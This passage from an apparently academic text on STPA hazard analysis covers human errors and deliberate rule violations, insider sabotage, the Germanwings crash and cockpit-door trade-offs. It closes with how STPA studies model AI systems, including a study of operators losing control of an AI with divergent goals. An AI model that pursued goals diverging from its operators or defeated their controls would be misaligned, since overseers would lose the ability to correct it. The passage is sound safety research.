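| The people who could report a problem don't think it is worth their time | A doctor whose own test contradicts the home test has no duty to report it, and may suspect that the patient used the test wrongly |

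In two of these scenarios, the FDA may know enough about the faulty device and still delay, in one because it is pursuing a different goal and in the other because of pressure from above. A better supply of test data would not prevent either delay.

The original study found six scenarios for this unsafe control action, and Harrington's process added eleven. This suggests that the prompts help, but it is weak evidence of how much they help. The second analysis could build on the first, and any analyst who spent more time on the same question would probably find more scenarios. A fairer test would give two groups the same time and only one of them the prompts. Harrington acknowledges that her comparison was not a rigorous validation.

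Harrington also worries that the number of prompts could overwhelm an analyst. Her table lists 23 unsafe control actions for the FDA, so applying every prompt to each would mean considering about 2,600 possible explanations for one controller. Some would be duplicates, because a person's goals influence what they pay attention to, and the same scenario can come up under both headings. She suggests that a future tool could select the relevant prompts automatically.

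### Where the contents of the boxes come from

A "mental model" or "current goal" box is only as accurate as the evidence used to fill it in. Written procedures are the easiest place to start. They show what the organisation wanted the person to do, but they are a less reliable record of what people actually do. Stringfellow points out that checklists are usually written as if a person can finish one step before starting the next, but real control tasks often overlap. She adds that a control algorithm may exist only in someone's head. Training records help show which situations a person has practised and which would be new to them.

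Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Stringfellow recommends them for studying safety culture, since an analyst is unlikely to learn from a company's vision statement whether its staff tolerate shortcuts. Incentives are also useful, particularly for inferring goals. If a company says that safety comes first but rewards only output, an analyst can make a fair guess about its employees' goals before interviewing them.

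Much of the rest comes from psychology that people share. An analyst can assume that an operator will have limited short-term memory, tend to favour information that confirms what they already think, and find it hard to notice that an expected signal has not arrived. Stringfellow reports that most people who monitor an automated process get so bored after about twenty minutes that their mental model becomes inaccurate. Such regularities are especially valuable in hazard analysis because they let the analyst say a good deal about operators who may not have been hired yet. It is much harder to say as much about a learned controller that nobody has observed.

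The psychology that all people share doesn't fully explain how operators behave. According to Stringfellow, younger pilots at Korean Air in the late 1990s found it hard to question older captains and phrased their suggestions softly, and the airline had one of the worst safety rankings in the world. Training changed how the crews communicated, and the airline's record improved. An analyst who relied only on general facts about memory and attention would have missed the younger pilots' deference, which is why Stringfellow's guidewords include "history", which covers cultural norms.

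### What the prompts assume about good faith

Harrington writes that "rarely do humans intentionally choose unsafe actions", so she defines a scenario as an explanation of why a controller would *reasonably* give an unsafe command. Stringfellow likewise asks why a decision made sense to the person at the time, partly to keep investigators from stopping once they have someone to blame. The working assumption that an unsafe action seemed reasonable to the person who took it is usually right, and it pushes the analyst to look for something in the system that engineers can repair.

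It also assumes that people will tell the analyst what they know, though Harrington recognises that they may not. Employees who expect punishment for departing from procedure will hide their workarounds, even when they need them to meet management's other targets. Several of her prompts cover this kind of silence, and one covers a controller who suspects that a source is withholding or editing data. The people the analyst interviews could withhold information in the same way.

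One of the goal prompts does allow for a controller who knows that a command will lead to an unsafe result. The controller's incentives favour something other than what is best for the system, so the controller may give the command anyway, expecting "the best outcome for them". The choice is deliberate but understandable, and the prompt points to changing the incentives as a remedy. It would fit a clinician who, to avoid a reprimand, acknowledges a result without reading it. None of the 113 prompts describes a controller whose aim is the loss itself, such as an employee who wants the hospital to come to harm.

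## Errors and deliberate violations in human factors research

A clinician who acknowledges a result without reading it deliberately skips a step but doesn't want to harm the patient. Human factors researchers call this a violation. They distinguish it from an error, in which the person did not mean to depart from the rule or plan, and from sabotage, in which the person wants the damage. The British psychologist James Reason developed much of this scheme, and his interest in violations began with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

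### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes Reason's 1990 definition of an error as any occasion when a planned series of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome, and the failure is not due to chance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), Reason classifies errors by the person's intention. If the person didn't intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary and not an error. If the person intended one action and did another, or forgot to do it, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake.

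In his medical examples, a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease but uses the wrong formula has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease requires an adjustment.

Mistakes fit the controller model easily, since one doctor has a flawed rule and the other lacks a belief. Slips fit less easily, because the physician who wrote 5 milligrams had the right beliefs and decided on the right dose, but made an error when writing it down.

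### What makes an act a violation

An act is a violation only if the person knows the rule and intends to depart from it. A driver who speeds because she missed the sign has made an error, while one who saw the sign but speeds because she is late for work has committed a violation.

A violation does not require an intent to harm. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008) explains that people who commit violations intend the non-compliance but usually not the bad outcome. The Chernobyl operators disabled several safety systems to finish testing an electrical device meant to keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. The test plan required some of these departures from the rules. The operators would surely have stopped if they had expected an explosion. If violations required an intent to harm, the scheme would have no good category for these operators,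 who were neither saboteurs nor people who had made an absent-minded slip.

The two conditions exclude some acts that investigators often call violations. Reason discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* as a violation because sailing with the bow doors open broke shipping regulations. But the captain wrongly believed the doors were shut, so on a strict reading he did not violate that rule. He did knowingly rely on a reporting system in which silence meant that the doors were shut. The ship had only two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations, and management had earlier refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge.

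Reason lists four explanations that petrochemical workers gave for not following procedures. Some said the job wouldn't get done otherwise, and some preferred to rely on their own skill. Both are reasons for a violation. Others didn't know the procedure existed or assumed they knew what was in it. Those departures look more like errors, so counting every departure from procedure as a violation will overstate the number of violations.

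Reason treats sabotage, from teenage vandalism to terrorism, as a separate category and mostly leaves it out of his account. He also points out that people can cause disruption on purpose without breaking any rule. During disputes on Britain's railways, train crews "worked to rule" by taking every break they were due, and by the end of the day trains were scattered all over the country. An investigator therefore can't tell what someone was trying to achieve just from knowing that they followed the rules.

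### Four kinds of violation

Reason classifies violations as routine, optimising, situational or exceptional, according to what leads people to commit them. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018) applied these categories to community pharmacies. They interviewed 24 pharmacists and support staff in north-west England and north Wales about times they had knowingly broken procedure, and collected 31 cases.

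| Kind of violation | What leads to it | Example from a pharmacy | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A shortcut saves effort, and people take it regularly | Not measuring the water for an antibiotic accurately | 14 |
| Optimising | The person wants something more from the work than getting it done, or finds the rules too restrictive | Repeatedly selling the same patient a medicine meant for short-term use | 4 |
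| Situational | Staffing, time or equipment makes it hard to do the job within the rules | Skipping steps in the accuracy check when short of staff | 8 |
| Exceptional | An emergency or other rare situation arises | Supplying a controlled drug past its expiry date to a patient who urgently needed end-of-life care | 5 |

The boundaries between the categories are not obvious. Jones and colleagues sorted the cases separately, then discussed them until they agreed. Reason describes optimising violations as largely about thrills, as when a driver enjoys speed or a bored mariner passes close to another ship to show off. The motives in the pharmacy cases in this category are more commercial and bureaucratic. In one, an area manager told a pharmacist not to report that a patient had received a controlled drug by mistake, because the report would mean a lot of paperwork.

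Reason's example of a situational violation comes from British Rail, whose rule book prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some coupling shackles were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. To join those wagons right away, a shunter had to stand between them, and a number of shunters died each year doing so. Reason thinks such conflicts tend to grow as an industry matures, because managers respond to each accident by prohibiting whatever the victim was doing. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks, while the range of actions needed to finish the job on time may not.

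The shunters broke the rule to achieve the goal the railway had assigned them, so a violation alone does not establish goal divergence. The driver who speeds for pleasure is a better candidate, because he has added his own goal, enjoyment, to that of reaching his destination.

### The evidence from drivers

Errors and violations might differ in theory but go together in practice, if careless people commit more of both. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) tested this in *Errors and violations on the roads* by asking 520 drivers, in a 50-item questionnaire, how often they committed errors and violations. They then used a statistical method to group items that the same people tended to report.

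The behaviours fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors, and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, while women reported more harmless lapses, though they may have been more honest about them. The age pattern supports the distinction between violations and errors, because we would expect a general tendency towards bad driving to affect both.

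Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found the same three types in a survey of over 1,600 drivers. Blockey and Hartley (1995), in *Aberrant driving behaviour*, ran a smaller replication with 135 drivers in Western Australia. They also found three factors, but theirs were general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. Young drivers in their sample committed more of the dangerous errors, which doesn't match the original finding on age. Some later researchers have found four factors, with aggressive violations separate from the rest. The broad split between errors and violations has been replicated more consistently than any particular list of subtypes.

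All of this evidence is self-reported, and drivers can report only the errors they noticed. The method also distinguishes only between drivers' general tendencies. It can show that people who often speed are not especially likely to misread junctions, but it cannot show whether a particular driver ran a red light on purpose.

### Why people break rules

Reason says that people deciding whether to violate a rule roughly weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. The benefits, such as saving time or effort, are immediate, while the drawbacks seem remote and an accident seems unlikely. After a few violations without consequences, the person has learned that the shortcut works. Young men who think highly of their own skill are the most likely to violate rules, and they may be experienced and not especially prone to error.

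Violators often misjudge the risks. Reason's research on driving found that habitual violators overestimate their control over risky situations and underestimate the chance of harm. In another study he cites, young men put their risk of becoming victims of street crime at about a seventh of its true level. A violation can therefore involve a false belief, as when a driver knows the speed limit but underestimates the danger of exceeding it.

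Reason attributes half the problem or more to bad procedures. In the nuclear industry, nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems could be traced to procedures that were wrong, out of date, unworkable, missing or impossible to understand. A survey of a large petrochemical plant in north-west England found that the use of procedures was 80 per cent for safety-critical and quality-critical jobs but only 10 per cent for maintenance. Many people relied on private notes known as "black books", which staff passed on to new members of their group. Fifty-six per cent of operators used them, and so did 51 per cent of managers.

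Verschuur, Hudson and Parker (1996), whose work Reason reports, compared two explanations of violations among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. The first used four factors: whether people expected to violate, whether they saw an opportunity to work another way, how skilled and powerful they felt, and how well the work had been planned. These accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in violating. The second explanation, that people violate unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for only 20 per cent. Together, the two accounted for only 67 per cent.

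Reason concludes that detection and punishment produce only marginal improvements. That may be right, but the comparison makes the first explanation look better than it is, because one of its four factors is the person's own estimate of how likely they are to violate. That estimate is close to the behavior it is meant to predict. A manager also can't do much with knowing that people who expect to break rules tend to break them. Opportunity and planning are more useful because a company can change both.

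Hospital data also suggest that violations depend on the circumstances of the work. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science of sociotechnical systems and safety* describes a study of medication procedures at two highly regarded paediatric hospitals. Staff reported similar levels of violation at both hospitals, but levels differed between units and between steps of the procedure, and violations were more likely in emergencies.

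### How work drifts towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers an explanation of how a whole organisation might come to work unsafely without anyone deciding that it should. A single decision to break a rule wouldn't explain this. Rasmussen starts by observing that any job leaves people some freedom in how to do it, and he pictures this freedom as a space with three boundaries. Past one, the company fails economically. Past another, the workload becomes unacceptable. Past the third, the work is no longer functionally acceptable, so an accident may follow.

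Two pressures act on people inside this space. Management pushes for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to spend less effort to avoid an excessive workload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary. Local conditions also vary from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different methods, which Rasmussen compares to the random "Brownian" movement of molecules in a gas. These variations give people many chances to find cheaper or easier methods, so the work is likely to migrate steadily towards the boundary of safe work.

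Backup protections can hide this migration. If a plant has several independent defences and someone neglects one, the others usually prevent any ill effect, so that person has little reason to stop. How close any one person is to causing an accident then depends on which defences other people have neglected, perhaps in another department. Before the *Herald* capsized, different people had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, berths and timetable, and none was well placed to see how the decisions combined. Leveson makes a similar idea central to STAMP, arguing that a system can become highly dangerous through a series of adaptations without anyone deciding that it should.

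Rasmussen supports his account with court reports on major accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases show that drift can precede a disaster, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because court reports leave out the many other companies that presumably faced the same pressures and either corrected themselves or were lucky.

Drift also complicates the definition of a violation. The first workers to take a shortcut know they are breaking a rule. A new employee who learns the shortcut from them may never have read the rule, and so would meet neither condition of the definition. The same act could therefore be a violation on one shift and ordinary practice on another. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2022) review research on a closely related process, the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept deviations as normal.

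*Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) applies the idea of migration to medicine. It argues that violations may paradoxically be a sign of high safety, because people can only violate constraints that exist. In very safe systems, violations may even become more frequent than errors. A hospital with few recorded violations might therefore have excellent staff, or might just have few rules.

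In their model, a migration away from standard procedure can reverse or progress to harm. They regard violations as unavoidable, because staff have to adapt to a changing system, but they think managers can still control them. Their remedies depend on how far the migration has gone, and include relaxing some constraints, having colleagues check each other more, and restricting the few individuals who are dangerous.

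### Different remedies

Fixing the conditions that provoke errors reduces how often they happen. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a large proportion of the incidents happened at a small number of signals. This suggests that particular drivers were less of a problem than signals that were hard to see or badly placed, and moving a signal helps every driver who passes it. Training works well for the junior doctor who didn't know about kidney disease, but less well for absent-minded slips, which people make even when they know what they are doing.

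Neither remedy would have helped the shunters much, because they knew the rule and could see the wagons. They needed a coupling they could connect from a safe position. Reason's general advice is to make compliance more attractive instead of trying to deter violations, which means writing procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job.

Before removing an obstacle, however, a manager should find out why it is there. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, distinguishes obstacles put there for safety, such as a check of protective equipment, from accidental ones, such as a shortage of resources. If workers are working around a shortage, the manager can supply what is missing. If they are skipping the equipment check, the manager may be able to make it quicker, but removing it would defeat its purpose.

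Incentives can help too. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia reports on incentive plans at two American mines over 11 and 12 years. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11 per cent of their original level at one mine and about 2 per cent at the other. But these figures are for lost days, not violations, and a bonus for avoiding accidents could also encourage people to hide injuries.

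Besides catching offenders, supervisors can guide workers on the spot when no procedure fits. For this, Reason wants first-line supervisors who have done the work themselves and whom the workers respect.

Rasmussen is wary of simply adding a safety margin, because people adapt to it. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes may use up the extra safety by driving harder. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency, but only while they continue. He would rather identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping at that boundary.

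In many accidents both kinds of remedy apply. Reason notes that the violation itself often does no harm, and that people die because of an error they make while committing it. For example, a shunter who breaks the rules by standing between moving wagons could be killed if he stumbles. The railway could protect him by removing his motive for standing there or by making a stumble less likely, and the first is clearly better if it can be done.

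### The objection from hindsight

Rasmussen's work also gives grounds for objecting to the whole category of violations. He argues that people practically never follow rules to the letter, because whoever writes an instruction can't foresee all the local conditions. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find and blame someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, though the investigator might have thought nothing of that practice beforehand.

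Other critics add that departures from the rules often keep work safe. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, urges safety professionals to treat people as a solution to harness rather than a problem to control. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform supports his view. The emergency procedure told workers to gather near the top of the accommodation block, and most of those who obeyed died there. Some divers ignored it, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

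Hindsight affects the judgement of whether a violation was wrong more than the judgement of whether it was a violation, because the two conditions concern what people knew and intended at the time. The divers knowingly departed from the instruction, which would still be true if the accommodation block had turned out to be safe. Reason's later classification accordingly separates the quality of the rule from the person's compliance. It includes "correct violation" and "mistaken compliance", and he uses Piper Alpha to illustrate both.

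This doesn't remove hindsight altogether. Reason wants to judge an action by how accurately the person perceived the danger, but concedes that with military commanders the outcome usually decides whether breaking the rule was correct. Investigators also have to reconstruct what people knew and intended at the time.

The pharmacy interviews suggest that the critics are right about some violations and too generous about others. The patient who needed end-of-life care was probably better off because someone broke the rule. It is harder to say this of a customer who bought an unsuitable medicine because staff skipped the usual questions to avoid holding up the queue. For this reason, Jones and his co-authors recommend combining the two views of safety.

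One pharmacist, short of staff and with patients reaching over to pick things up, skipped the full accuracy check and gave someone 500-milligram tablets of a drug instead of 850-milligram ones. The pharmacist then closed the shop rather than continue that way, and two hours later a second pharmacist arrived from another store. While the staff kept the queue moving by skipping checks, the area manager had much less reason to send help.

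## How STPA represents people who break rules

A control structure for that pharmacy would show an arrow from the area manager down to the pharmacist, labelled with the checking procedure. The arrow would look the same whether or not the staff did the checks. Leveson and Thomas stress that including a command in a control structure does not imply that people will obey it. The analyst works out later how people might respond to a command.

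STPA also has no step for comparing behaviour with the rules, and people can give an unsafe command while following every instruction. Suppose air traffic control tells a crew to descend when another aircraft is directly below them. Descending would be an unsafe control action, while refusing would disobey air traffic control but keep the two aircraft apart. Leveson and Thomas note that pilots have final authority over their own aircraft, even though air traffic control manages the airspace.

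A crew might refuse a sound instruction to slow down because they are running late. The refusal appears twice in the analysis. For air traffic control, it is a correct command that had no effect, which is STPA's second type of loss scenario. For the crew, not slowing down while closing on the aircraft ahead is an unsafe control action. The crew's entry is more useful because it requires the analyst to explain the crew's decision.

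STPA's standard list of causes helps only a little with that explanation. The nearest entry is a controller that receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it, which Leveson and Thomas list under inadequate process models. The reasons they give for a controller ignoring feedback include being switched off or busy with another task. But a crew who read a warning, believe it and carry on anyway have an accurate process model, so their choice fits better under the control algorithm.

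### From a broken rule to a loss scenario

Before working on a dangerous machine, a maintenance worker should cut off its power, lock the switch and keep the key, so that nobody can start the machine. Safety engineers call this procedure lockout/tagout. Leveson and Thomas cite a study by the United Auto Workers, an American union, which attributed 83 of 414 deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout procedures.

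They then give ten sample scenarios in which the worker in charge cuts the power too late or not at all. All ten involve a false belief. For example, the worker thinks she has isolated the right component, or that a colleague has already done it. None describes a worker who knows the machine is live and reaches in anyway. The list is only a sample, but this omission matters because many of Reason's petrochemical workers said the job wouldn't get done if they followed the procedures.

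An analyst can add the missing scenario without changing the method. The analyst first names the unsafe control action, which here is reaching into the machine while the power is on. "Worker breaks the lockout procedure" would be the wrong entry, because an unsafe control action has to lead to a hazard, and skipping the lock on a machine that is already unplugged may harm nobody.

The analyst then asks why reaching in seemed reasonable. Suppose the machine jams several times a shift, each jam takes a minute to clear, the locks are in an office ten minutes away, and the supervisor's bonus depends on output. The factory could respond by fixing the cause of the jams, keeping a lock at the machine, or changing the bonus. It could also fit a guard that cuts the power when opened, which would protect even a worker who still wanted to skip the lock.

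Leveson and Thomas describe a case from an aircraft factory that was introducing robots. Nathaniel Peper, then a master's student at MIT, led a team of eight through an STPA analysis that took three weeks and about 300 hours of work. Workers there steered powerful motorised vehicles that carried aircraft parts, and the vehicles had scanners to stop them before they hit anything. Elsewhere in the company, workers had already bypassed scanners that were faulty or badly calibrated, because the scanners kept them from finishing their tasks and put them behind schedule.

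A worker who switches off a scanner knows that it is off and can watch the path more carefully. The next driver may not know, because the vehicle runs normally and gives no warning. So a collision could result from one person's violation and another's false belief. The team's scenarios covered the false belief more thoroughly. The team listed seven possible causes of a collision with the scanners deliberately turned off, such as a driver who doesn't know about the scanners, doesn't see the obstacle, or thinks the vehicle is in a different mode. None of the seven explains why somebody turned the scanners off. Leveson and Thomas explain that only when they discuss the redesign.

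The team suggested letting workers turn the scanners off openly, with warning lights or a tone to alert everyone nearby, rather than simply making the prohibition stricter. They also considered having the drive motors sense resistance, so that the vehicle would stop if it pushed against something. The warning would correct the next driver's belief, and the motors would limit the damage no matter who had disabled the scanners or why. Neither change would fix the badly calibrated scanner that gave workers a reason to bypass it, and official permission might lead them to bypass it more often.

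### Leveson's case against stopping at blame

Leveson thinks that punishing whoever broke a rule, though the easiest response, usually leaves the cause in place. The handbook gives an example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. The pilots were braking too hard and too long because the simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose that they normally feel when an aircraft stops. The university could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best solution was to add the dip to the software.

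Those pilots hadn't broken a rule, but the argument also applies to people who have. If a factory dismisses a worker for bypassing a scanner, the next worker faces the same scanner and schedule. Leveson also wants staff to be able to raise safety concerns without fear, because managers can't repair a scanner if nobody admits switching it off. She adds that when leaders look for someone to blame, they usually choose a person at the lowest possible level, who probably had no say in the schedule.

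Leveson still wants people to be accountable. She recommends giving each level of an organisation clear responsibilities, and warns that if everyone is responsible for safety, nobody is. She objects to ending an investigation once someone is found to be at fault. This objection is weaker when someone meant to cause harm, because removing that person removes part of the cause. But the investigator would still need to learn how one person was able to do so much damage.

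### Designing against an attacker

To cover malice, Leveson and Thomas add a question to the fourth step of STPA about whether an adversary could have caused the problem. The earlier steps stay the same. An adversary might introduce a flaw into the control algorithm, forge or block feedback, or interfere with a command on its way to the controlled process. In one of their aircraft scenarios, Autobrake sends the right command, but an attacker has already switched the wheel brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses it.

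This approach goes back to Young and Leveson (2013), who introduced a version of STPA called STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They begin with the vulnerable states that an attacker could exploit and look for ways to keep the system out of them, whereas security analysts often begin with who might attack, what they want and how they would get in. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines hazards and vulnerabilities the same way and counts both intentional and accidental losses. For example, an aircraft that cannot brake after landing is in danger whether a valve has stuck or an attacker has blocked the command. A backup braking system that shares neither the valve nor the computer network would help in both cases.

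This saves the analyst a lot of guesswork, because listing the ways an aircraft could fail to stop is much easier than listing everyone who might want that to happen. But intent can still affect how well a safeguard works. Suppose an aircraft has two identical brake computers, each of which fails on one landing in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on only one landing in a million. But an attacker who finds a way to disable one can probably disable the other in the same way, so the second computer adds little protection. Two computers of different designs would be safer.

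*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for not considering security problems that aren't safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality. Someone who copies patients' records may never give a command that leads to a physical hazard, so an analyst who lists only safety losses could miss the theft.

### When the controller is the adversary

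The security questions mostly concern an outsider who corrupts some part of the control loop, but an insider may be the controller. For example, a thief might steal a pharmacist's password and place false orders for controlled drugs, or the pharmacist might place the same orders and take the drugs home. A new password would stop the thief but not the pharmacist, who needs it to do the job. In the pharmacist's case, no adversary has introduced a flaw, unless the analyst counts the pharmacist's own intentions as a flaw.

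STPA-Sec can still lead the analyst to a useful constraint. The vulnerable state is that drugs can leave the pharmacy without anyone else noticing, so the person who orders them must not be the only one who counts them. This protects against both thefts and honest mistakes in the records. The method therefore works fairly well for choosing constraints on insiders, but it is less helpful for explaining what the insider did, because the security questions are about tampering and the pharmacist's actions did not result from tampering.

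### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 crashed in the French Alps on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killing all 144 passengers and six crew. The captain had left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, refused to let him back in. EHS Today's *Germanwings Crash Sends Airline Safety into a Tailspin* (2015) reports that the captain can be heard on the recording trying to force his way in.

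The Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), which investigates civil aviation accidents in France, found that the co-pilot had intentionally set the autopilot to descend until the aircraft hit the ground. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) adds that he had a severe mental disorder. China Daily's *Germanwings crash caused deliberately by mentally ill copilot* (2016) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this was a "deliberate and planned action". BEA's *Final Report* (2016) states that the investigators' sole objective is to improve safety, not to apportion blame, which is also Leveson's approach.

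*The System Theoretic Accident Modelling and Process (STAMP) of medical pilot knock-out events* (Schmid, Vollrath and Stanton, 2018) has since extended STPA to pilots who become incapacitated or crash deliberately. The example below is separate and applies the handbook's categories to the BEA's findings.

Suppose the unsafe control action is that the co-pilot commands a descent to an altitude below the terrain. STPA's four general causes explain very little about it. No other controller ordered the descent. The co-pilot was ill but could still operate the aircraft. His process model was accurate in the ways that mattered, since he knew what the autopilot would do and that the captain was outside the cockpit. His illness may have given him false beliefs about himself, but better cockpit displays wouldn't have corrected those. The only cause left is the control algorithm, and that classification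 is no more informative here than it was for the gentle Autobrake. In the earlier notation, his beliefs b were accurate and his decision rule d was competent, but his goal g was to cause the loss.

The analysis does produce clear safety constraints. The first is that the aircraft must not fly into terrain, whatever the pilot commands. Automation could enforce this by blocking the descent. But pilots sometimes need to land away from a runway or overrule a faulty sensor, and the automation might not be able to tell those cases from a deliberate crash.

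Another constraint is that nobody should be able to control the aircraft while shutting out everyone who could intervene. This conflicts with the purpose of the stronger cockpit doors that airlines had installed to keep out hijackers. Baum (2015) points out in *Germanwings Flight 4U9525* that such a door can also keep the crew from overpowering a pilot who has locked himself inside. These doors typically have an emergency code that lets the crew in after a short delay unless someone inside refuses. The table shows what the door would need to do in three situations.

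| In the cockpit | Outside the door | Response from inside | What the door should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying normally | Hijacker | Refuses entry | Stay locked |
| Unconscious pilot | Crew member | None | Open |
| Pilot who intends to crash | Captain | Refuses entry | Open |

The lock receives the same signal from a pilot facing a hijacker and a pilot who intends to crash, but it should keep the door locked in the first case and open it in the second. The emergency code works when the pilot is unconscious and can't refuse entry. No lock that relies only on this signal can handle all three cases, so the designers had to decide whom to trust, and they chose the person inside. The choice was understandable, but the danger was not new. Baum mentions a captain who had earlier crashed the Mozambique Airlines plane he was flying.

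Changing who was in the cockpit was easier than redesigning the door, which stayed the same. According to Nori (2020), the crash led to procedures that required at least two crew members in the cockpit during flight. When one pilot left, a flight attendant could come in and, if necessary, open the door. The European Aviation Safety Agency recommended this arrangement in 2015, but in 2016 it let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017.

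An STPA analysis of the two-person rule would have to treat the flight attendant as another controller. The attendant might not recognise a dangerous autopilot setting, or might not be strong enough to stop the pilot. The rule also puts another person within reach of the controls each time a pilot leaves, and that person could be the attacker. These problems help explain why an airline might decide against the rule, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

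A third constraint is that an airline must not assign a pilot who is medically unfit to fly. This requires feedback about pilots' health, and STPA's usual questions work well here. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* reports that private doctors knew about Lubitz's severe mental health problems but did not inform the aviation authorities, because the guidelines on medical confidentiality were unclear. Lubitz also withheld information because he feared losing his licence. The authorities therefore had to decide whether he could fly without information they needed. The BEA's 11 recommendations included better evaluation of pilots' mental health, clearer limits to confidentiality and more support for pilots.

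Schmid and colleagues found that preventing deliberate crashes now depends on medical rules and pilot support programmes. They regard the cockpit door's design and the balance between privacy and public safety as unresolved trade-offs. They also classify these crashes as a special subtype of pilot incapacitation, which they say existing procedures already handle very well. This grouping suits medical certification, since doctors may be able to detect both risks. It is less useful in the cockpit, because a pilot who intends to crash may try to stop a colleague from taking over, which an incapacitated pilot would not do.

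### Whether the motive matters

Designers can often prevent the harm from an unsafe command without knowing why somebody might give it. Automation that reliably prevented flight into terrain would have stopped Lubitz, and it would also protect passengers from a crew who were lost in cloud or unconscious. This is useful because motives are difficult to discover in advance, and people can lie about them.

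STPA also has an advantage over methods that rank hazards by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, and they don't let analysts delete an unsafe control action because a safeguard exists. An analyst who thought a suicidal co-pilot too unlikely to consider would still have to find ways to prevent the fatal descent.

However, few constraints hold all the time, and a person's motive affects how they respond to the gaps. Flying reports that Lubitz waited until he was alone. Suppose the captain is out of the cockpit for five minutes of a two-hour flight. An error that is equally likely at any moment has about a 4 per cent chance of happening while the captain is away. A pilot who intends to crash can wait for those five minutes. The captain's presence therefore protects well against the co-pilot's errors but very little against a planned crash.

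Motive also affects whether a repair will work. The warning light on the factory vehicle would help if a worker had turned off the scanners to keep up with the schedule, because that worker doesn't want to hit anyone and colleagues could keep clear. A saboteur would learn from the same light that the scanners were off. The threat of dismissal might deter the worker, but probably not someone who plans to die.

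STPA's standard causes and security questions don't prompt the analyst to consider these differences. The analyst could also ask, for each constraint, how a controller who wanted the loss would respond to it. This seems worth doing for anyone with enough authority to defeat the safeguards on their own, but probably not for every controller, because it brings back some of the guesswork about motives that Young and Leveson were trying to avoid.

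The analyst would need to consider more than one motive for pilots to hide an illness. A rule that permanently grounds anyone who reports depression would remove some dangerous pilots, but it would also give others a reason to hide their illness, including many who pose no danger and could recover with treatment. A support programme with a route back to flying gives those pilots a reason to come forward. It is less likely to reach a pilot who has already decided to crash, so the airline also needs information that doesn't depend on the pilot's honesty. Private doctors are one of the few sources of such information, but patients may stop confiding in them if they expect to be reported.

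## What STPA studies of AI systems do with the AI's goals

An analyst who applies STPA to an AI system has to decide early whether to model the AI as a controller or as part of the controlled process. If the AI is a controller, the analyst gives it a process model and a control algorithm, and has to ask what the model contains and how the algorithm chooses actions. The AI has neither if it is part of the controlled process, and the analyst mainly asks whether it responds correctly to commands. Neither role has a place for the AI's goal, so each study has had to put the goal elsewhere or leave it out.

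### Controller or controlled process

STPA allows an AI to be a controller. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) includes a student project that treated Tesla's Autopilot as one. The unsafe control actions in the project included not braking enough for an obstacle ahead.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt STPA to machine learning in general, and it found that an AI's role in the control structure can depend on how people use it. One of its three cases was a model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. If doctors are free to ignore the warnings, the model is only a tool. If the hospital requires doctors to use them, the model constrains what doctors do and is in effect a controller. In the second case, an artificial pancreas, the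 AI decides how much insulin a patient receives, so it is clearly a controller. In the third, the text-to-image models that artists use are controlled processes.

Rismani and colleagues also added a type of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do while its safeguards stay the same. The addition is useful, but it concerns the AI's capabilities rather than its goals.

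### An AI with its own goals under human operators

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes divergent goals more directly than the other studies do, and it puts the AI in the controlled process. Its diagram shows human operators controlling a system that contains an AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues wanted to help people who run AI systems find out how they might lose control of them. The study covers only the period when the system is in use, not its training, and leaves out automated AI controllers, AI that assists a human controller, and interactions between several AI agents. The researchers say the framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Its purpose is to organise thinking about control once such systems exist.

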